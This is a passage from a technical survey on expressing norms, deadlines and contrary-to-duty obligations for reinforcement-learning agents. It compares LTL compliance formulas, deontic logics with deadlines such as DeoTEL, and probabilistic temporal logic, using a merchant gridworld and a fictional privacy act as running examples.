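On finite traces, the end of the run serves as the missing deadline. In LTLf, □(at_home → ◇ at_market) is false of a run that stops while the merchant is on the road, but would have been true if the run had continued until the merchant reached the market. Whether the run satisfies the formula therefore depends on the episode time limit, which the engineer may have chosen for other reasons.

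During a run, it is more useful to ask what could still happen. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) sorts unfinished traces into those that will satisfy a formula however they continue, those that will violate it however they continue, and those still open. Under the sundown norm, the trace is open while the merchant is on the road in daylight. If the merchant has not been to the market by sunset, violation is certain. A visit to the market does not make compliance certain, since the merchant could go home and trigger the norm again. Under the "some day" norm, every trace stays open until the run ends.

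Evaluating the "some day" formula after every step, to make it checkable, would turn a duty to act some day into a duty to act immediately. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses a reading of this kind for safety properties, in which a trace complies only if each of its non-empty prefixes satisfies a given LTLf formula. The compliance specification of the sundown norm keeps its meaning under this reading, but the "some day" formula changes. A prefix that ends with the merchant at home has no later step for a visit to the market, so it fails unless the merchant is at home and at the market in the same step.

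Whether a prefix is bad also depends only on its labels, not on what the agent can do. In the earlier calculation, the merchant was certain to be late after its fourth idle step, but the trace up to that point is still not a bad prefix. The formula allows a continuation with `at_market` on the very next step, because the distances are in the model of the environment. We can therefore detect the failure from the formula alone only at sunset, and detecting it at the fourth idle step also requires the transition probabilities.

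## What linear temporal logic leaves out of obligation

A compliance specification picks out the traces in which the merchant keeps a norm, but nothing in it means "the merchant ought to". Logicians disagree about how much this matters. The recent dispute began with a legal example in which LTL seemed to give the wrong result.

### A privacy act in temporal logic

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. His example is a fictional Privacy Act based on Australian law, with three sections:

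1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before looking at it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical information, realises its mistake, and destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the company for collecting the personal information. But it never had permission to collect that information, so section 3 still prohibited it from collecting medical information, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

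To write the Act in LTL, he needs formulas for "forbidden" and "permitted". Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, so P(p) = ¬O(¬p). The temporal operators are related in the same way, since ◇p = ¬□¬p. He therefore writes "p is forbidden" as □¬p and "p is permitted" as ◇p.

His first attempt has two problems. If there is a court order, the formulas contradict each other, because the general ban gives □¬personal and the order gives ◇personal. The defence in section 2 also needs a condition meaning "the ban is in force and someone breaks it", but □¬personal ∧ personal can never be true. He solves the first problem by making the ban conditional on having no order. For the second he adds an operator for duties that make up for a violation:

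φ ⊗ ψ = □φ ∨ ◇(¬φ ∧ ◇ψ)

This is true if φ never fails, or if φ fails at some step and ψ is true then or later. The Act then becomes four formulas.

| Intended norm | Formula | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collect personal information without an order, or else destroy it | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) | Without an order, the company never collects personal information, or it destroys some after collecting it |
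| An order permits collecting personal information | order → ◇personal | A company with an order collects personal information at some point |
| If personal information is off limits, so is medical information | □¬personal → □¬medical | A company that never collects personal information never collects medical information |
| Permission for personal information extends to medical information | ◇personal → ◇medical | A company that collects personal information also collects medical information at some point |

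All four formulas are true of the company that collected both personal and medical information at step 1 and destroyed the personal information at step 2. The formula □¬personal → □¬medical should be false of this company, but it restricts only companies that never collect personal information, so breaking the ban on personal information exempted the company from the ban on medical information.

Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, make the same kind of argument about software that checks business processes against the law.

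### Describing the compliant traces

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". Under the formula order → ◇personal, a company that obtained a court order and decided not to use it would be in breach. They propose leaving obligation and permission out of the formulas and describing the traces directly:

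- Fully compliant: □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroyed) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed)))

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these. The company's trace is violating, because the company collected medical information without an order at step 1. Alechina, Dastani and Logan repeat the reply in their contribution to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics, 2018).

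Their formulas also avoid a fault in how Governatori's version handles court orders. If "¬order" holds at the start, his ban covers the whole future, so a company that has no order on Monday but obtains one on Tuesday would still have to destroy whatever it lawfully collected on Wednesday. Putting □ outside the conditional, as in □(¬order → ¬medical), makes the ban at each step depend on whether there is an order at that step.

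Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas in the reply set no time limit for destroying the information, so a company that has kept illegally collected files for ten years has not yet violated anything. This is the "some day" problem again, and a deadline would fix it.

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that his example defeats one formalisation and not LTL itself, and that someone could list all the acceptable traces and write formulas to fit them. He considers this useless for two reasons. First, people would have to work out which norms apply when before they could write the formulas, and that is the reasoning the logic was supposed to do. Second, if the formulas come from the system's own traces, checking the system against them will always succeed and reveal nothing.

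The first reason applies to the formulas above. Section 3 refers to having permission, but □(¬order → ¬medical) doesn't mention permission. Alechina and colleagues worked out for themselves that the Act permits collection exactly when there is an order, and then wrote the result as a formula. The second reason does not apply, because the formulas come from the Act, and a company's procedures can fail to satisfy them.

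Deontic logic does not automatically avoid the paradox. Governatori notes that it also arises in Standard Deontic Logic, the simplest and best-known system. In that logic, something is permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable situation, so if collecting the data and then destroying it counts as acceptable, collecting it counts as permitted. In a later keynote abstract, Governatori still argues that temporal logic either misses parts of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the expected legal ones.

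### The impossibility theorem

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues set out to prove that LTL cannot express obligation directly. They suppose that LTL has some operator, which can be written Ob(p, q), with two features. It directly represents "p is obligatory when q", and it is true of a trace exactly when the trace complies with O(p|q). They also assume that at least one obligation exists with which some trace complies. The proof then takes five steps:

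1. Choose an obligation O(p|q) and a trace that complies with it.
2. Ob(p, q) is true of this trace.
3. Since Ob(p, q) represents "p is obligatory when q", its negation ¬Ob(p, q) represents "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
4. Nobody can violate a permission, so the trace complies with this one too.
5. ¬Ob(p, q) is therefore true of the trace as well, which contradicts step 2.

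The assumption linking truth to compliance was stated only for obligations, but step 5 applies it to the negation of an obligation. Without that extension, there is no contradiction. The punctual formula □(q → p) describes compliance with O(p|q), and its negation, ◇(q ∧ ¬p), describes a violation of that obligation, which does not mean that the obligation didn't exist.

The theorem therefore shows that no operator can match compliance for obligations and also, when negated, for permissions. This limitation has little to do with time, because the proof doesn't use "next" or "until", only the fact that a formula and its negation cannot both be true. Any logic with ordinary negation would face the same problem if it equated truth with compliance.

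Standard Deontic Logic separates what ought to be the case from what is. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal situation, whether or not p holds in the actual one, so "You ought to keep your promise" can be true of someone who breaks it. In linear temporal logic, □(q → p) is false of a trace that violates the duty, and the formula does not otherwise record that the duty existed.

### What a defender of LTL could give up

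A defender of LTL could drop the claim that the formula represents an obligation and use it only to describe compliant traces. Neufeld and colleagues do this, as Alechina and colleagues did before them. Such formulas are enough for checking a trace, but nobody can build larger statements about duties from them, such as section 3 of the Privacy Act, which has the form "if you may collect this, you may also collect that".

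Another option is to translate permissions separately, instead of negating the formula for an obligation. Since nobody can violate a permission, its compliance formula must be true of every trace. But permission to collect medical information and permission to sing in the street would then have the same formula, so we could not write a rule that depends on one but not the other.

The defender could also stop treating truth as compliance and add a label for the norm itself. Let `banned` be true whenever the ban on collecting personal information is in force:

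□(banned ↔ ¬order)

□(banned → ¬medical)

The formula ◇(banned ∧ personal) then expresses a violation of the first ban, and "not banned" expresses a permission that can be true or false whatever the company does. The company's trace violates the second formula at step 1, as the lawyers would expect. No sensor can detect `banned`, so either someone writes a formula that defines it, as here, or another program works out which norms are in force and supplies the label.

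A similar, older idea in deontic logic defines "p is obligatory" as "if p fails, there is necessarily a violation", with a special marker for violations. "Necessarily" refers to all possible futures, but an LTL formula describes only one. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) therefore uses CTL*, a temporal logic that adds "on every possible future" and "on some possible future" to the operators of LTL. Its violation markers record who violated which norm and when, so two months of unpaid rent count as two violations. A second norm can also take effect when the first is violated. For example, someone who drops litter in a plaza pays a fine only if they don't pick it up in time.

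### Duties that follow a violation

The fine for litter is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Other examples, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, are apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying a fine for overdue books. We need such duties because people neglect their primary duties, and what they do afterwards still matters.

Forrester's "gentle murder" example (1984) consists of two norms: you ought not to kill, and if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. The two norms are consistent. Not killing is best, a gentle killing is much worse, and a violent killing is worse still.

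Suppose Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he ought to do it gently. In Standard Deontic Logic, these norms lead to a contradiction if Smith kills Jones. He then ought to kill Jones gently. Killing someone gently entails killing them, and in this logic, if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it entails. So Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts the first norm.

Many deontic logicians respond by using conditional obligations, such as O(gentle | kill), and ranking situations instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, describe these rankings as "degrees of ideality". The obligation to kill gently then means that in the best situations where Smith kills, he does so gently, and it no longer implies that he ought to kill.

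Time can separate the two duties in some cases. If you promise to help a friend on Friday and don't turn up, the duty to apologise applies on Saturday, when it is too late to keep the promise. But killing and killing gently happen in the same act, so a logic that represents only the order of events cannot separate the duty not to kill from the duty to kill gently if you do kill.

### Full and weak compliance

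Writing the two norms in LTL produces no contradiction:

□¬kill ∧ □(kill → gentle)

The difficulty is deciding which traces should count as compliant. Neufeld and colleagues call a trace fully compliant if it complies with every obligation, and weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, it complies with another obligation that applies exactly when that violation occurs. A fully compliant trace is therefore also weakly compliant, whereas Alechina and colleagues kept the two groups separate.

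| Trace | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No killing | Yes | Yes |
| Every killing is gentle | No | Yes |
| At least one violent killing | No | No |

The duty to kill gently makes no difference to the full-compliance formula. A trace that satisfies □¬kill never triggers this duty, and a trace that contains a killing already violates the formula. Neufeld and colleagues prove more generally that removing a contrary-to-duty obligation leaves an equivalent full-compliance formula, provided no other obligations conflict with the pair. An agent trained on this formula would have no reason to prefer a gentle killing to a violent one.

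Under weak compliance, the ban on killing makes no difference, because the whole formula reduces to □(kill → gentle). An agent that never kills satisfies this condition automatically, but so does one that kills any number of times, as long as it always kills gently.

The second result has exceptions. In an example from the Journal of Applied Logics article, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days. If the customer misses that deadline, they must pay with 5% interest within 15 days, and if they miss that one too, with 10% interest within a month. Paying only at the last stage is not weakly compliant under the definition above, because the customer also violated the duty that was supposed to make up for the first violation. If we delete the original 7-day duty, the same payment becomes weakly compliant. Neufeld and colleagues exclude such chains from their result, along with cases in which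 some other norm depends on the primary duty being in force.

Weak compliance is a reasonable standard for the Privacy Act, since destroying the data unread is a legal defence, but it is a terrible standard for murder. The two cases have the same logical structure, in which a second duty applies if someone violates the first. Whether the second duty makes amends or only limits the harm depends on what the norms mean, and whoever writes the formula must already know which it does.

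### The Pacifist Merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested both standards on the pacifist merchant, whose two norms are:

F(at_danger)

O(negotiate | at_danger)

The merchant cannot leave the area around its home without crossing one dangerous area, but it can go around the other.

The full-compliance formula reduces to □¬at_danger, and the merchant can never leave its home area. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on dangerous areas and described negotiating by its effect, which is to empty the merchant's bags:

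□(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ ○ empty))

The formula requires the merchant to have goods when it is in danger and to have none at the next step. It does not discourage the merchant from entering dangerous areas, and the most rewarding path that Neufeld and colleagues found for the merchant goes through both of them. The normative supervisor, given the same norms, produced the intended path, which crosses only the dangerous area that the merchant cannot avoid.

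This comparison is indirect, since Neufeld and colleagues chose the LTL paths by hand from those that obeyed the formulas. They did so because the shielding tool they wanted to use was still under development. The results therefore show which paths they took the formulas to allow, not what a shielded agent would have done.

Running the formula through a tool might also have exposed a problem. Handing over goods does not move the merchant to another cell, so if that cell is still labelled dangerous at the next step, the merchant is in danger with empty bags. The formula is then false, and it would forbid the path it was written to allow. Using the label for an ongoing attack as the trigger would avoid this, since handing over the goods ends the attack.

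On this map, it would not be enough to rank whole traces by the two standards, with full compliance first and weak compliance as a fallback. Neufeld and colleagues suggest something like this for future work, with an agent that pursues full compliance when it can and weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely. Every trace that leaves home violates □¬at_danger, so a path through one dangerous area and a path through both fail full compliance equally. If the merchant negotiates each time, both paths are weakly compliant. The task reward would then break the tie, and the merchant would go through both dangerous areas.

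The supervisor avoids this because it evaluates every step afresh. When the merchant approaches the second area, the ban still applies and the merchant can obey it, whatever happened in the first. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also evaluates contrary-to-duty obligations from the point of violation. Its test forces the agent to make a move that breaks its primary duty, then checks the secondary duty from the resulting state. An LTL-based agent could do something similar if the formula restarted after each violation, or if each violation carried a separate penalty.

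### Exceptions and priorities

Exceptions are easier to handle than contrary-to-duty obligations, but they take work. Adding another formula to a specification can only rule out more traces. A permission that acts as an exception has to let some traces back in, so it cannot be a separate formula. The writer has to change the formula for the norm it suspends. If p is always obligatory, with permission to do otherwise when q is true, the combined norm is O(p|¬q), and its formula is:

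□(¬q → p)

Conflicts between norms work the same way. If a driver must stop at red lights but making way for an ambulance takes priority, the weaker norm applies only when there is no ambulance:

□((red ∧ ¬ambulance) → stop)

When a norm is written in linear temporal logic, every norm that outranks it adds another condition to its trigger. In defeasible deontic logic, both norms could stay unchanged, and a separate statement would specify which one overrides the other.

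The rewriting is harder to manage when norms refer to each other. Suppose an amendment to the Privacy Act lets judges revoke court orders. The formula for personal information becomes □((¬order ∨ revoked) → (¬personal ∨ ◇destroyed)), which keeps the defence in section 2. The formula for medical information also needs the new condition, even though section 3 has not changed, because the original formula replaced "permitted" with "has an order". If the person updating the specification misses this, a company whose order has been revoked can still collect medical records.

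Neufeld and colleagues consider such rewriting tedious but possible, and software can do some of it. They tested it on a merchant that may pick up wood only if it has none. In a second version, felling a tree also counted as deforestation, and permission to pick up wood also gave permission to fell a tree, the same kind of link as in section 3 of the Privacy Act. The resulting formulas had `has_wood` in the trigger of both bans. In each version, the best path the formulas allowed, again chosen by hand, matched the supervisor's. In the first version, the merchant still felled trees whose wood it was not allowed to take, because the game rewarded felling them.

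## Deontic logics with deadlines and persisting duties

Linear temporal logic can express a duty only as a condition on traces. Some logicians have instead kept a separate operator for obligation and worked out how a duty starts, continues and ends over time. In their logics, a duty can be in force now whether or not anyone later fulfils it.

### Obligation with a deadline built in

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, treat "a must happen before d" as a single kind of obligation. They work with branching time, in which each state has many possible futures. With a marker `viol` for violations, one can write the idea in CTL, a simpler relative of CTL*:

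O(a before d) = ¬E(¬a U (¬a ∧ d ∧ ¬viol))

E means "in some possible future". The formula rules out every future in which the deadline arrives, the duty is still undone, and `viol` is false. If the merchant ought to reach the market before sundown, then `viol` is true at sundown in every future in which it has not arrived by then.

Once the formula is true, it stays true from state to state until the merchant gets to the market, so the duty continues after sunset. The label `sundown` remains true all night, so `viol` has to be true at every step of the night until the merchant arrives.

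The formula is also true in some cases where nobody has imposed a duty. For example, it is true if the merchant is certain to reach the market in time, because it could not fail in any future.

An agent would need a model of its possible futures to evaluate the formula, and a model-free learner does not have one. Such a learner could still learn from `viol` if a separate program tracked the duty and set the marker.

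### Duties with intervals

A customer who misses the due date on a bill still owes the money, but a baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, point out that earlier work had typically not addressed what happens after a deadline. Their logic attaches an interval to each duty, so OBL pay:[1, 10] means that paying is obligatory from day 1 to day 10. Rules start, end and check the duties:

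get_invoice:t ⇒ OBL pay:[t, max]

OBL pay:t, pay:t ⤳ ¬OBL pay:[t + 1, max]

get_invoice:t, OBL pay:t + 31 ⇒ viol:t + 31

Here max is the last day in the model. Under the first rule, a duty to pay starts when the invoice arrives and has no set end. The second rule ends the duty the day after payment. Its wavy arrow marks a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The third rule records a violation if the duty is still in force 31 days after the invoice.

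A customer who pays on day 20 fulfills the duty early and so does not violate the norm on day 31. A customer who never pays violates the norm on day 31 and still owes the money.

The interval in the second rule matters. In the paper that introduced these rules, the defeater covered only day t + 1. Taken literally, that would free the customer on day 21 and bring the duty back on day 22, because the first rule would still apply. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007), a short case study of a marina contract, uses the full interval.

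Changing the rules gives other kinds of deadline:

| Duty | In force | Violation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay within 30 days of the invoice | From the invoice until payment | Still unpaid on day 31 | The duty continues, and a duty to pay a fine begins |
| Deliver a cake before the wedding | From the order until delivery or the wedding | No cake when the wedding begins | The duty lapses, and the customer need not pay |
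| Keep a positive bank balance for 30 days | From day 0 to day 30 | Any day without a positive balance | The bank blocks the account |

Governatori and colleagues sort deadlines by four questions with two possible answers each: whether the rule is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achieving or maintaining something, whether there is a sanction, and whether the rule outlasts its deadline. Nine of the sixteen combinations make sense. For example, a right to return goods within 30 days cannot outlast its deadline, because the right ends then.

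A learning agent would need a clock among its labels to use these rules, and for some of them it would also need to know the deadline in advance. The rule for the cake derives a duty that lasts from the order date to the wedding date, so both dates must already be among the facts. That is reasonable for a wedding, and for sundown if it always comes at the same step, but a driver near a convoy does not know when the last lorry will pass. Governatori and colleagues mention an alternative in which the duty starts without an end date and a termination rule ends it. An agent could follow that version one step at a time.

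Governatori and colleagues also proposed software that would generate the scenarios the marina contract allows, check a given scenario, and remind customers who had not paid. They found that a clause renewing the contract unless someone withdrew had several possible translations, with different legal meanings.

### Deadlines that move

If a norm's trigger stays true, it is not obvious whether the deadline is postponed. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, compare two cases. In the first, people must leave a building within 10 minutes of an alarm, and they should still be out by minute 10 if the alarm keeps ringing. In the second, a loudspeaker announcement that everyone must leave within 10 minutes is repeated two minutes later, which arguably moves the deadline to minute 12.

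Hindriks and van Riemsdijk write a norm as a triple (c, φ, ttf), where c is the trigger, φ is the condition to achieve and ttf is the time allowed to achieve it. If c is true at time t and φ is not, the norm produces an obligation with the deadline t + ttf. Logicians call this step detachment. A ringing alarm could trigger detachment repeatedly, so they add two relations between norms, blocking and cancelling. A norm that blocks itself cannot produce a new obligation while an earlier one is in force, which gives the right result for the alarm. A norm that cancels itself replaces its earlier obligation with a new one, which suits the announcement.

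An obligation ends when someone fulfils it or another norm cancels it. Some obligations also end at their deadline, like the duty to deliver the cake, and the designer lists which ones do. If an obligation is still in force when its deadline passes, the next state records a violation, and every later state keeps the record. The record includes the deadline, so a teacher could take off more marks the later an assignment comes in.

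In the LTL formula for a recalled library book, repeated triggers work as they do for the alarm. Each recall starts its own count, and the earliest count still applies, so a second recall gives the borrower no extra time.

Cancellation is risky if the agent controls the trigger. Suppose the merchant must reach the market within ten steps of being at home, and each visit home replaces the old deadline with a new one. The merchant could then gather wood nearby forever by returning home every nine steps. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude endless postponement from their theory by assuming that every chain of shifted deadlines is finite, but a learning agent could still postpone forever in the game. Making the norm block itself would keep the first deadline in place.

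Their rule for fulfilment has a gap too. They give the example of someone who receives two 50-euro fines with different deadlines, and they track the two duties separately. But under the rule, every obligation to achieve φ ends once φ is true, whatever its deadline. If φ is "has paid 50 euros", one payment ends both duties, so the labels have to distinguish the payments.

To learn under these norms, an agent would need a list of the obligations in force and the time left for each. With self-blocking, one countdown per norm is enough. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk left the algorithm for maintaining such a list to future work.

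### The repeater in DeoTEL

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) say in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* that temporal defeasible logic has no working theorem prover. They designed their own logic, DeoTEL, so that existing software for answer set programming could handle it. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and a solver returns answer sets. An answer set is roughly a collection of facts that satisfies the rules and contains nothing the rules do not support.

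DeoTEL has two kinds of negation. The formula ∼p means that p is false, while ¬p means only that there is no evidence for p. A rule can therefore apply by default and give way when contrary evidence appears. O(p) and F(p) are obligation and prohibition as before, and permission is P(p) = ∼F(p). Two abbreviations track what happens to a duty:

O^f(p) = O(p) ∧ p (fulfilled)

O^v(p) = O(p) ∧ ∼p (violated)

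Soldà and colleagues reject adding deadlines by putting a whole temporal formula inside O, as in "it is obligatory to pay by January", because paying by January entails paying by February, by March and by every later date. In a logic where an obligation extends to everything it entails, one stated duty would create many unstated ones, and one payment would fulfil them all. Nobody could then count how many duties a person had fulfilled or violated, and that count matters when a learner is penalised for each violation.

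They use a template called a repeater instead. Rep_S(α) is a new basic fact meaning "α is being repeated until something in S happens". Two rules govern it at every step, with N for weak next:

Rep_S(α) → α

Rep_S(α) ∧ ¬⋁S ∧ ¬N ∼Rep_S(α) → N Rep_S(α)

By the first rule, α is true whenever the repeater is in force. By the second, the repeater stays in force at the next step unless a stopping condition in S is true now or another norm has cancelled it. The two obligations that last until a deadline are then:

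Maintenance: M_d(a) = Rep_{d}(O(a))

Achievement: A_d(a) = Rep_{d, a}((d ∨ a) → O(a))

A maintenance obligation produces a new duty at every step, up to and including the deadline, even after a violation. An achievement obligation produces the immediate duty O(a) only when a becomes true, which fulfils it, or when the deadline comes, which is the last chance to fulfil it. Either event ends the repeater.

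A missed achievement obligation therefore lapses, like the order for the cake. To keep a bill payable after the deadline, someone has to add a norm that starts a new duty when the first is violated.

### The merchant in DeoTEL

The sundown norm becomes:

□(at_home → A_sundown(at_market))

Suppose the merchant leaves home at step 0 and the sun sets at step 4. The repeater is in force from step 0. If the merchant reaches the market at step 2, O(at_market) is true at that step, the merchant fulfils it, and the repeater stops. If the merchant is still among the trees at step 4, O(at_market) is true at that step and the merchant violates it.

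The result does not always match the LTL compliance specification for the same norm:

| Run | LTL | DeoTEL |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time | Complies | Fulfilled on arrival |
| Never arrives | Violates | Violated at sundown |
| Arrives as the sun goes down | Violates | Fulfilled |
| Stays at home for five steps after dark | Violates | Violated five times |
| Run ends in daylight | Complies | No violation |

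In the third row, the duty arises on arrival and the merchant fulfils it in the same step, which is too late to satisfy the LTL formula. Ciabattoni and Neufeld worked on both formalisations, so two translations of a norm can disagree on edge cases even when the same people write them.

The fourth row shows a fault in the trigger. Every step at home after dark restarts the repeater when its deadline has already arrived, so a learner penalised for each violation would learn to treat a night at home as a serious violation. Replacing `at_home` with "at home at dawn" fixes this, just as it fixed the problem with the second trip to the market in LTL.

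There is also a mismatch between DeoTEL and the labelled MDP, whose states list only the facts that are true. On the road at sunset, the label `at_market` is missing, but O^v(at_market) requires the explicit fact ∼at_market. Without it, the merchant has a duty and no recorded violation. The designer has to add a default rule that treats a missing label as false:

□(¬at_market → ∼at_market)

### A dilemma in quarantine

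Soldà and colleagues test the logic on three pandemic rules:

- Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative.
- Someone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before they test negative.
- Someone who is violating the duty to quarantine must not report that they are in quarantine.

With p for a positive test, n for a negative one, q for quarantine and r for reporting, the rules are:

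□(p → M_n(q))

□((p ∧ q) → A_n(r))

□(O^v(q) → F(r))

Suppose a woman tests positive on day 0 while in quarantine. She puts off reporting, goes out on day 3, and is still out when she tests negative on day 5. Day 5 is her last chance to report, so O(r) is true. But she is violating her quarantine, so F(r) is true as well.

In Standard Deontic Logic, an obligation and a prohibition on the same act contradict each other. DeoTEL allows both as long as the trace specifies whether the act happens. Someone who is both obliged and forbidden to report violates the prohibition if she reports and the obligation if she stays silent. The same relaxation lets DeoTEL handle the gentle murder case.

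The logic records the violation but does not determine which of the two to choose. An agent in her position would commit the same number of violations either way. It could have avoided the dilemma by reporting before day 3 or by returning to quarantine by day 5, but seeing this requires foresight that the formulas do not provide.

### Exceptions, cancellations and fines

In LTL, an exception has to go into the trigger of the norm it suspends. In DeoTEL, the norm can stay as it is if its author writes it with a defeasible obligation:

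O^d(a) = ¬P(∼a) → O(a)

The duty applies unless something else is explicitly permitted. In the example from Soldà and colleagues, people may leave quarantine from the start of an emergency until it ends. The permission is itself a repeater, and it overrides the duty for exactly that period.

The achievement obligation O^d(at_market) matters only when the merchant arrives or at sundown, so a permission excuses a merchant who has not arrived only if it is in force at sundown. If bandits trap the merchant from noon until just before sundown, and the permission ends when they leave, the merchant still violates the norm.

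A norm can also cancel a repeater. In the pandemic example, the end of the lockdown cancels the duties to quarantine and report. The merchant's version might be:

□(market_closed → ∼A_sundown(at_market))

If the market closes while the merchant is on the road, the duty ends with no violation. If it closes while the merchant is still at home, one rule implies that the repeater is in force and the other implies that it is not, so the theory has no answer set. The author can prevent this by starting the duty only when there is no evidence that the market is closed.

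A violation can start a new duty, such as paying a fine for breaking quarantine by the end of the month. But a repeater is either in force or not, so someone who breaks quarantine on five days before paying owes only one fine. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's approach could keep five separate deadlines.

### Complexity and solvers

Soldà and colleagues prove that deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required grows exponentially with the length of the theory in the worst case. The corresponding problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete, so the memory grows only polynomially.

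They also identify a fragment of DeoTEL with the lower complexity. After the initial conditions, its rules may draw conclusions only about the next step. The rules may not offer alternatives ("p or q") or let facts support each other in a circle. Soldà and colleagues report that all their examples fit this fragment, and that a solver can build an answer set for a theory in it one step at a time.

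A theory in this fragment can be translated into LTL at manageable length. This does not conflict with the impossibility theorem for LTL, because the translation has no obligation operator. It turns O(p) into an ordinary label, `p_o`, and the rules determine when that label is true. The label `banned` worked the same way for the Privacy Act.

The procedure for preparing formulas for a solver also removes the special operators. It first breaks long formulas into short rules, with a new label for each part. It then replaces O(p), F(p) and ∼p with ordinary labels, and adds constraints that exclude contradictions and unresolved dilemmas. An existing solver called telingo can process the resulting temporal logic program. Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented the procedure when they published it, so there are no running times to compare with the worst-case result.

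### Joining these logics to a learner

No one appears to have trained an agent with any of these four logics. The normative supervisor combined a learner with a deontic logic that has no deadlines, and restraining bolts use temporal formulas without an obligation operator. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a different deontic logic in learning, Expected Act Utilitarian logic, which bases obligations on expected utility.

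Researchers now draw on both lines of work. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) concerns agents that plan with a model of their environment, and cites the supervisor, restraining bolts and an answer-set version of defeasible deontic logic. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) cites restraining bolts and earlier work on checking temporal norms with answer sets. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes a complete pipeline for normative agents. None of these titles refers to deadlines or persisting duties.

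DeoTEL would probably be the easiest of the four to connect, because a repeater needs little memory. The sundown norm would need only one extra label, recording whether the repeater is in force. Neufeld's precomputed table of violations could take that label as an input, and would then distinguish a merchant who had been to the market from one who had not. The agent would receive a penalty whenever O^v(at_market) was true. But the label supplies only memory, so the agent would still have to learn its chances of arriving in time.

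## Logics for obligations under chance

A merchant that sets off for the market at once still has a 0.8% chance of arriving after dark, because each move fails one time in ten. No policy can do better, so a norm that required certain arrival before sundown would be impossible to meet. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Linear temporal logic cannot express that limit, because each of its formulas is either true or false of a single trace.

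### Probabilistic computation tree logic

Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) puts the acceptable risk into the formula. Its state formulas are true or false in a state, and its path formulas are true or false of one possible future from that state:

State formulas: φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P_J(ψ)

Path formulas: ψ ::= ○φ | φ U φ | φ U^≤n φ

J is a range of probabilities, usually a bound such as "≥ 0.9". The formula P_≥0.9(ψ) is true in a state if the futures that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least 0.9. The bounded until, U^≤n, is like the ordinary one, but its second condition must come true within n steps. "Eventually φ within n steps" is written ◇^≤n φ and defined as ⊤ U^≤n φ. A typical requirement, from *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026), is that the probability of no failure within 10 steps is at least 90%.

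The "tree" in the name is the set of all futures that branch from the present state. Once the agent has a fixed policy, only chance makes them branch, and every future has a definite probability. Without a policy, the probability of reaching the market is undefined because it depends on what the merchant chooses, but one can still compute the highest and lowest probability that any policy would give.

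For the sundown norm, the formula "with probability at least 0.9, at the market within the steps left" is:

P_≥0.9(◇^≤n at_market)

After one idle step, the merchant has eight actions left. If it heads straight for the market, its chance of arriving in time is 0.962, as calculated earlier, and the formula is true. After two idle steps, it has seven actions left and a chance of at most 0.850, so the formula is false under every policy. The LTL formula for the same norm is violated only at sunset, eight steps later.

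Because n shrinks as the afternoon passes, this is a different formula at every step. A designer who wants a single formula can include the time of day in the state and use the label for sundown:

P_≥0.9(¬sundown U (at_market ∧ ¬sundown))

The second "¬sundown" rules out arriving in the step in which the sun goes down.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that probability thresholds can seem arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. The threshold also affects behaviour. A merchant that starts with a 99.2% chance and needs only 90% can stop once for wood and still meet the threshold, and if wood earns a reward, it will probably make that stop.

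In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own probability bound, so conditional norms put one bound inside another. "Whenever the merchant is at home at dawn, it has at least a 90% chance of arriving in time" becomes:

P_≥1(□(home_at_dawn → P_≥0.9(¬sundown U (at_market ∧ ¬sundown))))

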